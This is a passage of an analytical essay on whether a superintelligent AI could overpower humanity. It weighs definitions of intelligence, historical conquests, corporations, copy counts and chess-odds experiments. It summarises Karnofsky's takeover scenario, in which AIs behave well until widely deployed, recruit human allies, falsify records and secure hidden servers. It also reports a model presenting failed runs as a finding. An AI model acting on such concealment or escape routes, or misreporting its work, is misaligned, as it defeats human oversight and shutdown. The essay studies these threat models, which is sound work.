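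However, the revised definition does not guarantee victory. It compares agents that start from the same position, but an AI and humanity would not. It also takes an average, and an agent with a higher average can still lose a particular contest, as an Olympic decathlete would lose a 100-metre race to an Olympic sprinter. A definition guarantees victory only if it includes success against whatever opposition the agent faces, as the LessWrong post's does. Patel's objection applies again to that definition, because a dictator who has already crushed his opponents would count as very intelligent.

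### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Patel and recommend leaving intelligence out of the analysis. They argue that what matters for AI's effects on the world is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They regard the usual concept of "superintelligent" AI as incoherent. They expect AI to become very capable while people and organisations mostly keep control, with a growing share of human work consisting of controlling AI.

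Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in part, that test scores exaggerate what a system can do. Lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, and the exam emphasises subject knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving. They think other tests have the same problem, because the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble professional work. Ability also does not guarantee control. A company might use a model that knew more than any of its employees and still not let it sign a contract or move money.

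Narayanan, in a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguished three kinds of limit on human performance. In chess the limit is computation, so a machine that calculates more can far outperform people. In writing he considers the limit intrinsic, which suggests that machines may not be able to do much better than the best human work. In medical research the limit is knowledge, and a faster thinker may still have to wait for it. He argues that most tasks are not like chess. If he is right, the LessWrong post has taken its examples from the kind of activity in which superior skill matters most.

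The distinction between capability and power is not necessarily reassuring. Shevlane and Dafoe (2021), in *The Machinery of Power*, also separate the two, defining power as one actor's influence over another's behaviour. But they argue that an actor can exercise power only by performing certain tasks, and that many of these involve processing information, which AI can do. A government that taxes its citizens, for example, has to find out how much each of them earned. Shevlane and Dafoe mainly discuss AI as a help to those who already want power, but their argument is still a reason not to treat authority as wholly separate from ability, since a ruler whose officials could not carry out these tasks would have little power left.

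*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, criticizes a different part of their case. According to the reply, they start from the premise that AI's effects will arrive gradually, infer that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, and conclude that it is normal. Effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual. This seems a fair criticism of their forecast, but it doesn't affect the conceptual point that showing a system is very capable does not by itself show that it is powerful.

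### The dilemma

Patel's example and the LessWrong post together present anyone who argues from superintelligence to victory with a choice between two definitions.

On the **broad definition**, intelligence is the ability to get one's way despite opposition. The argument then runs:

1. A superintelligence is more able to get its way than all of humanity combined.
2. If its goals conflict with humanity's, one side fails to get its way.
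3. Therefore humanity fails to get its way.

This is valid, and premise 5 becomes true by definition. But premise 1 of the longer argument, that developers can build a superintelligence, now means that they can build something able to defeat all of humanity. A system's skill at mathematics or programming does not show that they can, because under this definition a system might be the best mathematician in history without being a superintelligence.

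On the **narrow definition**, intelligence is skill at reasoning, learning, science and similar work. Progress in mathematics and programming is then direct evidence that developers are approaching superintelligence. But this definition leaves open whether a system with that skill could defeat people who have less of it and much more of everything else. Premise 5 is therefore an empirical claim, and its defenders need evidence for it.

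Either definition is acceptable, but it is a mistake to use the narrow one when arguing that superintelligence is coming and the broad one when arguing that it would win. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that developers will build a system far better than people at reasoning and science, and a 50 per cent chance that such a system, if built, could defeat humanity. Under the narrow definition, the premises that superintelligence will be built and that it could defeat humanity have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. Under the broad definition, the probabilities are 0.4 and 1, because only a system that could defeat humanity counts as superintelligent. The product is 0.4 either way, since changing a definition cannot make anything more likely to happen. Using the narrow definition for the first premise and the broad one for the second gives 0.8, which is twice the correct figure.

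Bostrom's definition falls between these two. It concerns cognitive performance, including negotiation and strategy as well as physics. This breadth makes an AI victory over humanity more plausible but doesn't guarantee it by definition, since excellent strategists with small armies can lose wars. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, an entry in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes smarter-than-human AI as clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems. An AI could be better than every individual and still be weaker than eight billion people with governments. Yudkowsky also compares humans with other species and does arithmetic about the speed of neurons, which would be unnecessary if he thought the definition settled the matter.

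Other writers separate the definition from the forecast less carefully. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a LessWrong post about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, roughly equates superintelligence with the idea that intelligence beyond the human level brings large gains in the ability to steer the world. Someone who expected machines to surpass every scientist but the world to change slowly in response would then count as not believing in superintelligence. A commenter on the post suggested splitting the disagreement into separate questions, including how much intelligence is achievable and how strongly the world resists being changed by it. Separating these questions is better because they could have very different answers.

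The philosopher Joe Carlsmith avoids the problem in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by focusing on particular abilities rather than a general measure of intelligence. The systems that worry him outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that, done at an advanced level, grant significant power in today's world. He does not assume that these systems would overpower humanity. One of his premises is that some systems will seek power in ways that cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage, and a separate premise is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.

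AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* likewise treats the capacity to take control as something that must be argued for, and lists possible arguments. Superhuman AI might destroy humanity quickly, either because it is extraordinarily able or because some very destructive ideas are only slightly beyond human reach. Or it might gradually accumulate more power and resources than people have. Each is an empirical claim that could be false.

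### What the AI systems of 2026 can and cannot do

In 2026, AI systems proved several famous theorems, and in November they helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Bostrom had imagined a machine that would turn the Earth into computing hardware to solve that problem. If intelligence meant skill at mathematics, these systems would be superintelligent, or nearly so.

The same systems do less well at ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks drawn from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standard Epoch uses for its employees, and a score of 100 per cent would have meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In the October results, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent, and Epoch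 would have rejected or revised the work on every task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

Some of the failures came from poor judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return any answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to learn from. Hong and colleagues found that the models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

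Newer models did not change the verdict. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, so two models that are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results differed a good deal in how useful they were to one small organisation. Both tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts. Even technical skills do not improve quite in step. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

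Epoch's results cannot refute premise 5, because Epoch did not ask any model to seek power and nobody claims that these models meet Bostrom's definition. The results are evidence against inferring general ability from mathematical ability, and someone using the broad definition needs that inference to conclude from the theorems that superintelligence is close. This evidence may soon weaken, because AI agents are also improving at freelance work. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety measured how often agents complete real freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5 per cent when the test first appeared, and Fable 5, a predecessor of the models in Epoch's November test, reached 15.8 per cent.

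The business professor Ethan Mollick asked whether Claude Fable 5.2 amounted to artificial general intelligence, which he defined as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) answered "almost", but he pointed out that his definition leaves out dealing with the physical world and with other people. A system could therefore fully meet his definition without having the abilities that, if Patel is right about power, matter most.

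### Replies to Patel

Several readers objected that the differences in intelligence among humans are too small to show what a much larger difference would do. One asked whether humans and lions would be a better comparison. Another pointed out that people with an IQ of 70 do not become president, so power depends at least partly on intelligence, even if intelligence does not separate one president from another.

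A simple model shows why a weak correlation among people proves little. Suppose a person's power is the sum of two unrelated parts, one due to intelligence and the other due to everything else, such as family, charm and luck, and suppose the second part varies five times as much as the first. The correlation between intelligence and power is then

1 / √(1² + 5²) ≈ 0.2

That is weak enough that physicists would not run the world. Yet in this model, a being 50 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would gain ten times as much power from its intelligence as people typically gain or lose from all other factors. The model is invented, and it assumes that each additional unit of intelligence adds the same amount of power. Narayanan's remarks about writing and medical research are reasons to doubt that assumption. We can't tell from evidence within the human range whether the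 relationship stays linear, flattens or steepens beyond it. This is a problem for Patel's argument and equally for anyone who thinks premise 5 is obvious.

A comment on *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* points out that human brains all weigh about three pounds and run on about 20 watts, yet some people think far better than others. The commenter infers that the point of diminishing returns must be a long way off. This is some evidence that much greater intelligence is possible, but it is not evidence of how much power that intelligence would bring.

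A second group of replies concerns how an AI differs from a clever person. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay argues that human societies have to combine different people's abilities, and that authority goes to whoever is best placed to direct the others. A physicist may be hopeless at politics, and Trump knows little about what physics would let him do with his authority. An AI might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and thousands of its copies might pursue the same goals. Patel's remark about groups then counts in the AI's favour, since thousands of copies of one model are already a group, with few of the usual communication problems.

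Patel already concedes that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. He says only that training on valuable tasks such as coding does little to produce them. So the disagreement is partly about what developers will train for. They could train a system to negotiate, recruit allies and plan campaigns, and Bostrom expects an AI that is good enough at AI research to give itself such skills. But a proof can be checked in hours, while a political strategy may take years to succeed or fail and happens only once. If training works best where success is quick to check, political skill may lag well behind mathematical skill. Relying on a long lag would be unwise, though, because models have already been trained on so much text about politics and persuasion.

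The last reply is that power does come from authority and trust, but people will give these to AI because it is useful. This has already happened on a very small scale at Epoch. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks as models reach the required standard. Epoch handed over this work without being outwitted, and the same process could in principle extend from charts to budgets and then to the command of drones.

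People can withdraw authority gained in this way, just as they can withdraw the briber's, so a misaligned AI would have to replace it with something more lasting before they noticed the danger. High intelligence would presumably help with that, but we can't work out how much from a definition of intelligence, because it depends on armies, factories and people.

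## Evidence from history and from numbers

A definition cannot show that the more intelligent side wins, so defenders of premise 5, that humans would lose, look for cases in which it did. They most often cite humanity's dominance over the other apes. AISafety.info, a project that writes introductions to AI risk, argues that humans have power over chimpanzees because humans are smarter. It says humans would defeat all the world's chimpanzees banded together, even if the two species were equal in number.

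### Humans and chimpanzees

David Chapman objects in *Better without AI* that humans had their intelligence for hundreds of thousands of years before they became more powerful than chimpanzees. He says the technologies that made the difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution rather than any increase in innate intelligence. He thinks the Industrial Revolution almost certainly had nothing to do with people becoming innately smarter either. A commenter quotes the passage under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a LessWrong post about the analogy.

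The dates are consistent with this. If *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old and farming about 12,000, people spent 94 per cent of their history without farms, cities or writing. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, makes a similar point with two invented people. Alice is a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob is an average American of this century who can order drinks, furniture and electronics from across the oceans. Bob is far more powerful, but his own intelligence has little to do with it, because he draws on what millions of other people discovered, built and organised.

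Chapman probably understates what early humans could do. Long before farming, people with fire and stone tools had settled every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees stayed in tropical Africa. People could also learn from one another much better than chimpanzees can, presumably in part because their brains were about three times as large. So intelligence may well have been necessary for human power, even if culture was the more direct cause. Chapman's history is mainly evidence against the idea that intelligence brings great power quickly or to an individual working alone.

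The analogy also relies on a single pair of species. Chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards but do not rule them, and leopards sometimes kill chimpanzees, as the LessWrong post points out. Grace adds that elephants have in no sense defeated gnats. If cleverer animals regularly dominated less clever ones, there should be many examples, but humans seem to be the only clear one. The post suggests that humans crossed some qualitative threshold and leaves open whether there is another above them.

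The usual reply to Chapman accepts that culture was decisive and predicts that AI will be better at culture than people are. Commenters on the post argue that language models already absorb far more text than anyone could read, and that developers can copy a trained model in minutes, whereas a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train. They add that a system with expert knowledge of every field would not have to wait decades for a result in one field to reach another, and that its experience would not die with it. Grace's best guess is also that AI systems will be better than people at drawing on humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating.

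Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, thinks the analogy still fails. He sees the difference in understanding and technology between modern humans and chimpanzees as, in an important sense, a step from zero to one, which nobody can repeat. Even if an AI accumulated knowledge a hundred times faster than people, it would be doing something people already do. This is a good reason not to expect humans to be as helpless as chimpanzees, but people can lose a war to an enemy who is only somewhat ahead.

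Speed would also help an AI against humanity only if the AI kept some of what it learned to itself. Like Christiano, Grace expects companies to sell most of what such systems produce, so an AI that wanted to know more than humans did would have to withhold results from the people paying for the research.

### Small forces that conquered large states

All human societies have culture, so wars between them give some idea of how much a lead in accumulated knowledge helps. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) describes three early sixteenth-century conquests in which the attackers were hugely outnumbered.

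Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. He reached the capital, Tenochtitlan, which had more than 200,000 inhabitants, and took the emperor hostage in his palace. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of Tenochtitlan drove him out in 1520, but he returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies and captured the city.

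Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed his retinue and took him hostage, then ruled through him and later through a puppet emperor. Spain needed another 40 years to crush the last serious resistance. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually commanded about a thousand Europeans, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513.

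| Campaign | Disease | Allies | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico | Smallpox struck before the final assault | Tens of thousands of warriors, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule | Steel, horses and cannons, all new to the Aztecs |
| Pizarro in Peru | An epidemic had already killed an emperor and his heir | Some Inca generals and a puppet ruler | Steel, horses and guns, all new to the Incas |
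| Afonso in the Indian Ocean | No part in his success | Local forces in many battles | Better ships, armour and cannons, though some opponents had more cannons |

Several readers objected that disease was the main reason the Spanish conquests succeeded. One pointed out that smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, killed the emperor Huayna Capac and most of the other leaders, and so led to the civil war that Pizarro found. The same reader noted that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states had weapons no better than those of the Aztecs and Incas. Africans had immunity to the diseases that killed so many people in the Americas.

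Kokotajlo first cautioned that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories. Events in Mexico partly support him, since Cortés was holding the emperor hostage before smallpox struck. But Cortés then lost the city and took it only after the epidemic. Afonso is a better counterexample to the caveat because he won without an epidemic or a civil war, though he wanted ports and did not try to govern the lands behind them. His campaigns and the African comparison suggest that a small force could seize valuable positions from a healthy society, but that ruling a whole empire was much harder unless something had already weakened it.

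The Spaniards also relied on allies. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, at most about one attacker in 80 was Spanish. Kokotajlo's later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey you. The conqueror starts small, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. A conqueror who can divide his opponents never has to fight them all at once, which is a reply to arguments like Christiano's that compare a small team's resources with those of the rest of the world.

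One commenter on the talk was less sure that the Spaniards were using their allies rather than the other way around. The peoples of Mexico were often hostile to one another and sought partners against whichever local power was strongest. For years after the conquest, the Spaniards left most native institutions in place and governed through local elites. Tlaxcala, the most important allied city, received better treatment than its neighbours. But Spain eventually broke its treaties and took control of the whole region, so the allies had misjudged the ambitions of the stranger they helped. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover could look similar, with a human faction winning by following the advice of its AIs, which then end up in charge.

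Kokotajlo does not think weapons explain much on their own. The Spaniards' guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of the men gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He credits the conquistadors' strategy and diplomacy, which he traces to experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century.

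The conquistadors were not necessarily more intelligent than the people they conquered. In a discussion on Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, one participant denied that they were and attributed their success to disease and to weapons they had brought from home. Without those weapons, Europeans would have needed decades to make guns in the Americas. Societies accumulate both weapons and experience, so the conquests fit Chapman's account better than AISafety.info's. An AI would have no experience of taking over the world. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might give it the same benefit, but that is the question in dispute, and the conquests are not enough to settle it. They do show that an attacker can start with a tiny share of the world's resources and a modest technical lead and still win.

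It is harder to say how often such an attacker wins. Kokotajlo guesses that between six and a dozen other Spanish parties wandered the Americas, found little, and starved or met a similar end, as Cortés and Pizarro nearly did. He argues that he did not pick unusual successes, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. But no conqueror has ever taken the whole world. A commenter on the talk estimates that large premodern empires tended to stop growing at around 60 million people. The Mongol empire reached about 110 million and split up within a generation in a war of succession. Copies of one AI might be more loyal to each other than Mongol princes were, but we can't tell from these cases.

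### Corporations and nations

Corporations are a more familiar kind of powerful agent. Grace takes the usual argument for AI catastrophe and replaces "superhuman AI" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations pursue goals that only partly match other people's interests, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right goals, and a large one can do things no individual could, such as design an airliner. The conclusion is then that corporations will destroy humanity or gradually take control of its future. Corporations do cause real problems, but few people think they will do that, so Grace infers that the original argument proves too much.

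Grace anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that they are not intelligent or coherent enough to take over. She answers that the argument about AI must then include these features too. This seems right, and the features that matter are loyalty and size. Any employee could betray a corporation that planned a coup, a weakness that Bostrom thinks an AI would lack. Corporations are also very small compared with their opposition. The largest employer in the world has 2.1 million staff, about 0.04 per cent of the world's working-age population. The comparison with corporations would be much less reassuring if an AI had no disloyal members and did not have to remain so small.

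Corporations have done harm too. The English East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India until 1858, when the British state took its territories away. Like Cortés, the Company had local allies, and it also had Indian soldiers and a royal charter.

Grace uses the Manhattan Project to argue that organisations outperform even exceptional individuals. About a hundred thousand people took several years to build the atomic bomb, even with help from the mathematician John von Neumann. She concludes that we should not expect a machine somewhat smarter than a person to make better weapons than a hundred thousand people can. It might contribute a lot to one research project, as a great scientist does.

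Research on intelligence and income seems to support the same conclusion. In *Hive Mind* (2015), the economist Garett Jones describes a "paradox of IQ", which Patel draws on in his essay about power. People with higher test scores earn only modestly more than their neighbours, but countries with higher average scores are far richer. Institut Ostrom's *Hive Mind* (2018), an interview with Jones, cites his estimate that one IQ point is associated with about 1 per cent higher wages for an individual and 6 per cent higher GDP for a nation. Over ten points, those rates compound to about 10 per cent and 79 per cent. Jones attributes the difference to the ways capable people benefit each other. They tend to save more, cooperate more and vote with more information, and they do better at work where one person's mistake can ruin the whole product.

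The national figures deserve little trust. Much of the research on national IQ uses a database that the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen first published in 2002. According to the LSE blog (2023), its figure for Angola comes from 19 people and its figure for Eritrea comes from children in orphanages. The psychologist Rebecca Sear told Retraction Watch that the database has no scientific merit, and she is asking journals to retract the papers that use it. Jones also cites the economists Eric Hanushek and Dennis Kimko, who used international mathematics and science tests and found the same contrast between people and countries. But they thought their results overstated how much the scores cause growth. Wealth also improves scores, because richer countries can feed and teach their children better.

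Even if the sixfold difference were real, it would be a finding about production, and premise 5 is about conflict. Jones describes two experiments at Vanderbilt University that test cooperation and conflict separately. In one, students haggled over the price of tin, so one's gain was the other's loss. Higher scores on a business-school admission test did not help them get a better price. In the other, students negotiated a complicated lease between a developer and a department store, and pairs with higher average scores created more value to share. In these experiments, intelligence helped people cooperate but not win, although students differ far less in ability than a superintelligence would differ from a person.

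### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes, that if groups achieve so much more than individuals, machines no cleverer than a person might still be dangerous in large enough numbers. He accepts Bostrom's account of what a superintelligence could do but thinks the danger does not depend on it. The AI he imagines can do only roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do.

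Developers spend far more computing power on training a model than on running one copy. Once training is over, they can use the same amount of computing power to run a great many copies. In general,

copies running for a year = computing used in training / computing one copy uses in a year

Karnofsky takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts AI partly from estimates of how much computing the human brain does. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy uses about 3.15 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. Then

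10³⁰ / (3.15 × 10²¹) ≈ 317 million copies

This is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on the same machines. He expects they might soon number in the billions, each with the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader.

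The result assumes that the system can match people at nearly all remote work, and that its owner would stop training and devote that much computing to running copies. It also ignores any slowdown from moving data between memory and processors. Karnofsky chose 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is a tenth of the report's central estimate for running such a system, so using that estimate would give a tenth as many copies for the same training run. He says the report's central assumptions together would give more copies, because they also include a much larger training run at a later date.

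Karnofsky assumes that the copies want to overthrow humanity and coordinate with each other, since he is asking only whether they could succeed. His conclusion depends heavily on this assumption, because three hundred million copies that obey different owners would not act as a single force. Grace notes that only the part of their work directed at taking power would count. Karnofsky answers people who expect rival AIs to check one another by saying that the balance of power between companies would not help if the AIs sided with each other against people.

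The obvious human response is to turn the servers off. Karnofsky accepts that this makes the AIs' task harder, but he describes how they might prepare. They would behave well while companies deployed them throughout the economy, much as a population may avoid hopeless uprisings until it sees a real chance. Meanwhile, they could recruit human allies to rent property and servers, or falsify a company's records to show its machines doing ordinary work. Once they had a safe place to run, they could earn money, develop weapons and recruit more allies. He thinks there would be warning signs, but he points out that people can go from peace to civil war very quickly.

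Lee rejected the claim in Karnofsky's essay that an AI could turn money and labour into an army. Even with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, he argued, an AI could not build the factories it would need without someone noticing and stopping it. Large numbers of AI minds could therefore overpower humanity only if they could also secure machines and electricity.

### The calculation with current hardware and models

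The training runs of 2025 and 2026 were much smaller than the one Karnofsky imagined. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post from November 2024, used Epoch AI's code to project that the largest feasible runs would use 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and 9.7 × 10²⁶ in 2026. If each copy needs as much compute as Karnofsky assumed, that would be enough to run only 77,000 and 307,000 copies for a year.

But current models need much less computation than Karnofsky assumed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025) estimated that GPT-5 needed between 100 and 600 billion FLOP to produce a token, which is about three quarters of a word. At ten tokens a second, a common stand-in for the speed of human thought, one copy would use between 1 and 6 trillion FLOP per second, 17 to 100 times less than his figure.

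| Training run | FLOP per second for each copy | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumption, 10³⁰ FLOP | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| Projection for 2025, 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁴ | 77,000 |
| Projection for 2026, 9.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁴ | 307,000 |
| Projection for 2025, with GPT-5's running cost | 1 to 6 × 10¹² | 1.3 to 7.7 million |
| Projection for 2026, with GPT-5's running cost | 1 to 6 × 10¹² | 5 to 31 million |

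The last row is only an illustration, since the models of late 2026 may need more or less computation per token than GPT-5 did. Earlier guesses about this have been wrong. The researcher Tom Davidson calculated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it at human speed. He then assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or about 5 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion at a time.

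Epoch AI started from the output of OpenAI's machines rather than dividing up a training run. The researchers used the company's hardware and ChatGPT's traffic to estimate an output of about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. But a token from GPT-5 may achieve less than a token of human thought. On software tasks that took people an hour, the model used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which implies between 2.4 and 24 million workers. The researchers combined the two methods and estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate for the human brain would give only about 100,000.

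Epoch AI found that by 2026 memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can read their memory, often limited how many users or agents a model could serve more than arithmetic did. The total bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022 was growing 4.1-fold a year. In an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, Jason Li estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open ones. The high end for frontier models is about 3 per cent of the world's working-age population, though agents can work around the clock. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 scenario, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its computing power.

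These estimates differ by factors of a thousand or more, but the higher ones are already close to Karnofsky's, about ten years before the date he assumed. However, AI systems are not yet human-level workers. Epoch AI counts digital workers only on tasks that AI can already do, and no model has yet met its standard for employees. Thirty million agents with the same blind spots would not be equivalent to a country of competent people. If one system did meet Epoch AI's standard, its owner could run millions of copies almost immediately, without training each one.

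### If Karnofsky is right

If human-level systems could defeat humanity through sheer numbers, overpowering humanity does not require superintelligence. Premise 1 could then be weakened to say that developers will build systems that match people and are cheap to copy, rather than systems that greatly exceed people. Premise 5 could still hold for a large population of merely competent machines, even if critics are right to doubt that machines can be much better than people at persuasion, strategy or medical research.

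If the whole population counts as a superintelligence because together its members can do far more than any person, then corporations and governments count too. It is clearer to keep Bostrom's word "superintelligence" for a single intellect and treat numbers as a separate source of power. The danger of a model would then depend partly on how many copies people run and what they let the copies control, which tests of a single copy cannot measure.

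Karnofsky's argument does not require AI to be superintelligent, but it does require AI that could defeat humanity. He writes that if the biggest concerns about AI were mass unemployment, propaganda and similar harms, he would probably still be working on poverty in low-income countries. He thinks civilisation is robust because it survived two world wars without coming close to collapse, and he looks for threats that could end it permanently. This is a reason to prioritise the risk from AIs that could overpower humanity, but it does not show that every catastrophe requires such an AI.

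Running fewer copies would not necessarily remove the danger. Karnofsky, borrowing an image from the researcher Carl Shulman, compares a world that uses only a tiny part of its computing power for human-level AI to one covered in dry tinder that a spark could ignite. Anyone who rented enough of the spare computers could create a large population of AIs. A single AI could do the same by breaking into a few servers, copying itself and finding people willing to rent more machines for it.

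## Evidence from games and the limits of prediction

Conquests have many causes, so it is hard to say how much of any victory came from cleverness. Games are easier to interpret because both sides follow the same rules and the result is a score. Yudkowsky and Soares return to chess repeatedly in their book. Computers have beaten the best human players for decades, and someone who cannot predict a program's moves can still predict that it will win. The comparison supports premise 5 only if a conflict between humanity and an AI resembles chess in the ways that let the stronger player win.

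### Lee's objection to the chess analogy

In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the book for Understanding AI, Timothy B. Lee agrees that developers cannot train an AI to have exactly the goals they want, and he takes the prospect of superhuman AI seriously. He thinks the weakest step in the book's argument is the claim that such a system would become powerful enough to kill everyone.

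In chess, both players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. Generals know much less about their enemy and usually have to change their plans after the first battle. Chess players also start with equal material, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, whereas an AI trying to take over would start far behind governments and large companies. Lee points out that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War without gaining political power. Only governments could enrich uranium or intercept enemy messages on the necessary scale, so Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge.

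The point about hidden information could favour either side. Chess pieces are visible to both players, whereas an AI might conceal that it had begun to compete. The point about starting material is stronger and easier to test.

Lee adds that anyone can get an even game against a chess engine by running a second copy and playing the moves it recommends. He therefore thinks the relevant contest is between the best AI and humans advised by the second-best. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly cleverer than the smartest people, with rival companies a few months behind. This reply works if the AI advisers are loyal. A chess engine has no stake in who wins, but in Karnofsky's scenario the AIs side with each other. People who followed advice they could not check would also be in much the same position as the ministers who obey the adviser.

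### Chess with missing pieces

When chess players of very different strength want a fair game, the stronger one gives "odds" by starting without a piece. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried this against Stockfish 14, an engine far stronger than any human. Chess uses Elo ratings, which convert a difference in strength into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d / 400))

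Here d is the opponent's rating advantage in points. titotal estimated their own rating at about 1,100 and Stockfish's at 3,549. With d = 2,449, titotal would be expected to win about one in 1.3 million games.

When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten by playing safely and exchanging pieces. By the usual count (a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9), titotal started with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30 per cent. Once both sides had exchanged all their knights and bishops, the count was 27 to 18, a lead of 50 per cent, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

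titotal won about half the games against Stockfish when it played without two bishops. When Stockfish played without a rook, a handicap nominally only one point smaller, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. A rook usually stays in the corner until late in the game, so titotal's extra rook gave effectively no advantage in the opening. Humanity's armies could be like that extra rook, because they are no use against an AI until somebody notices the threat.

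titotal concludes that at some level of disadvantage no amount of intelligence is enough. But Stockfish was a poor choice for finding that level. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent will reply with the best moves, so it does not favour the lines that a human would find most confusing. A separate group of developers has adapted the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero for playing at odds, and the resulting bots keep the position complicated and avoid exchanges. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, argues that avoiding exchanges is right against any opponent, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

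Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports on three matches between the chess engine Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, whom The Spectator's *Man and machine* describes as the world number two. Nakamura lost heavily when Leela gave up a knight, lost again when it gave up a rook, and drew when it gave up its queen.

In March 2026, Kaufman offered 300 dollars to the first titled player who could outscore a bot that started without its queen while the human started without a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) reports that the bot scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, played at three minutes a player, so Kaufman added a second per move. Strong players then played more than 400 games at the slower pace. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, finished ahead of the bot, and he had a losing record on his first day.

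| Leela's handicap | Human side | Pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
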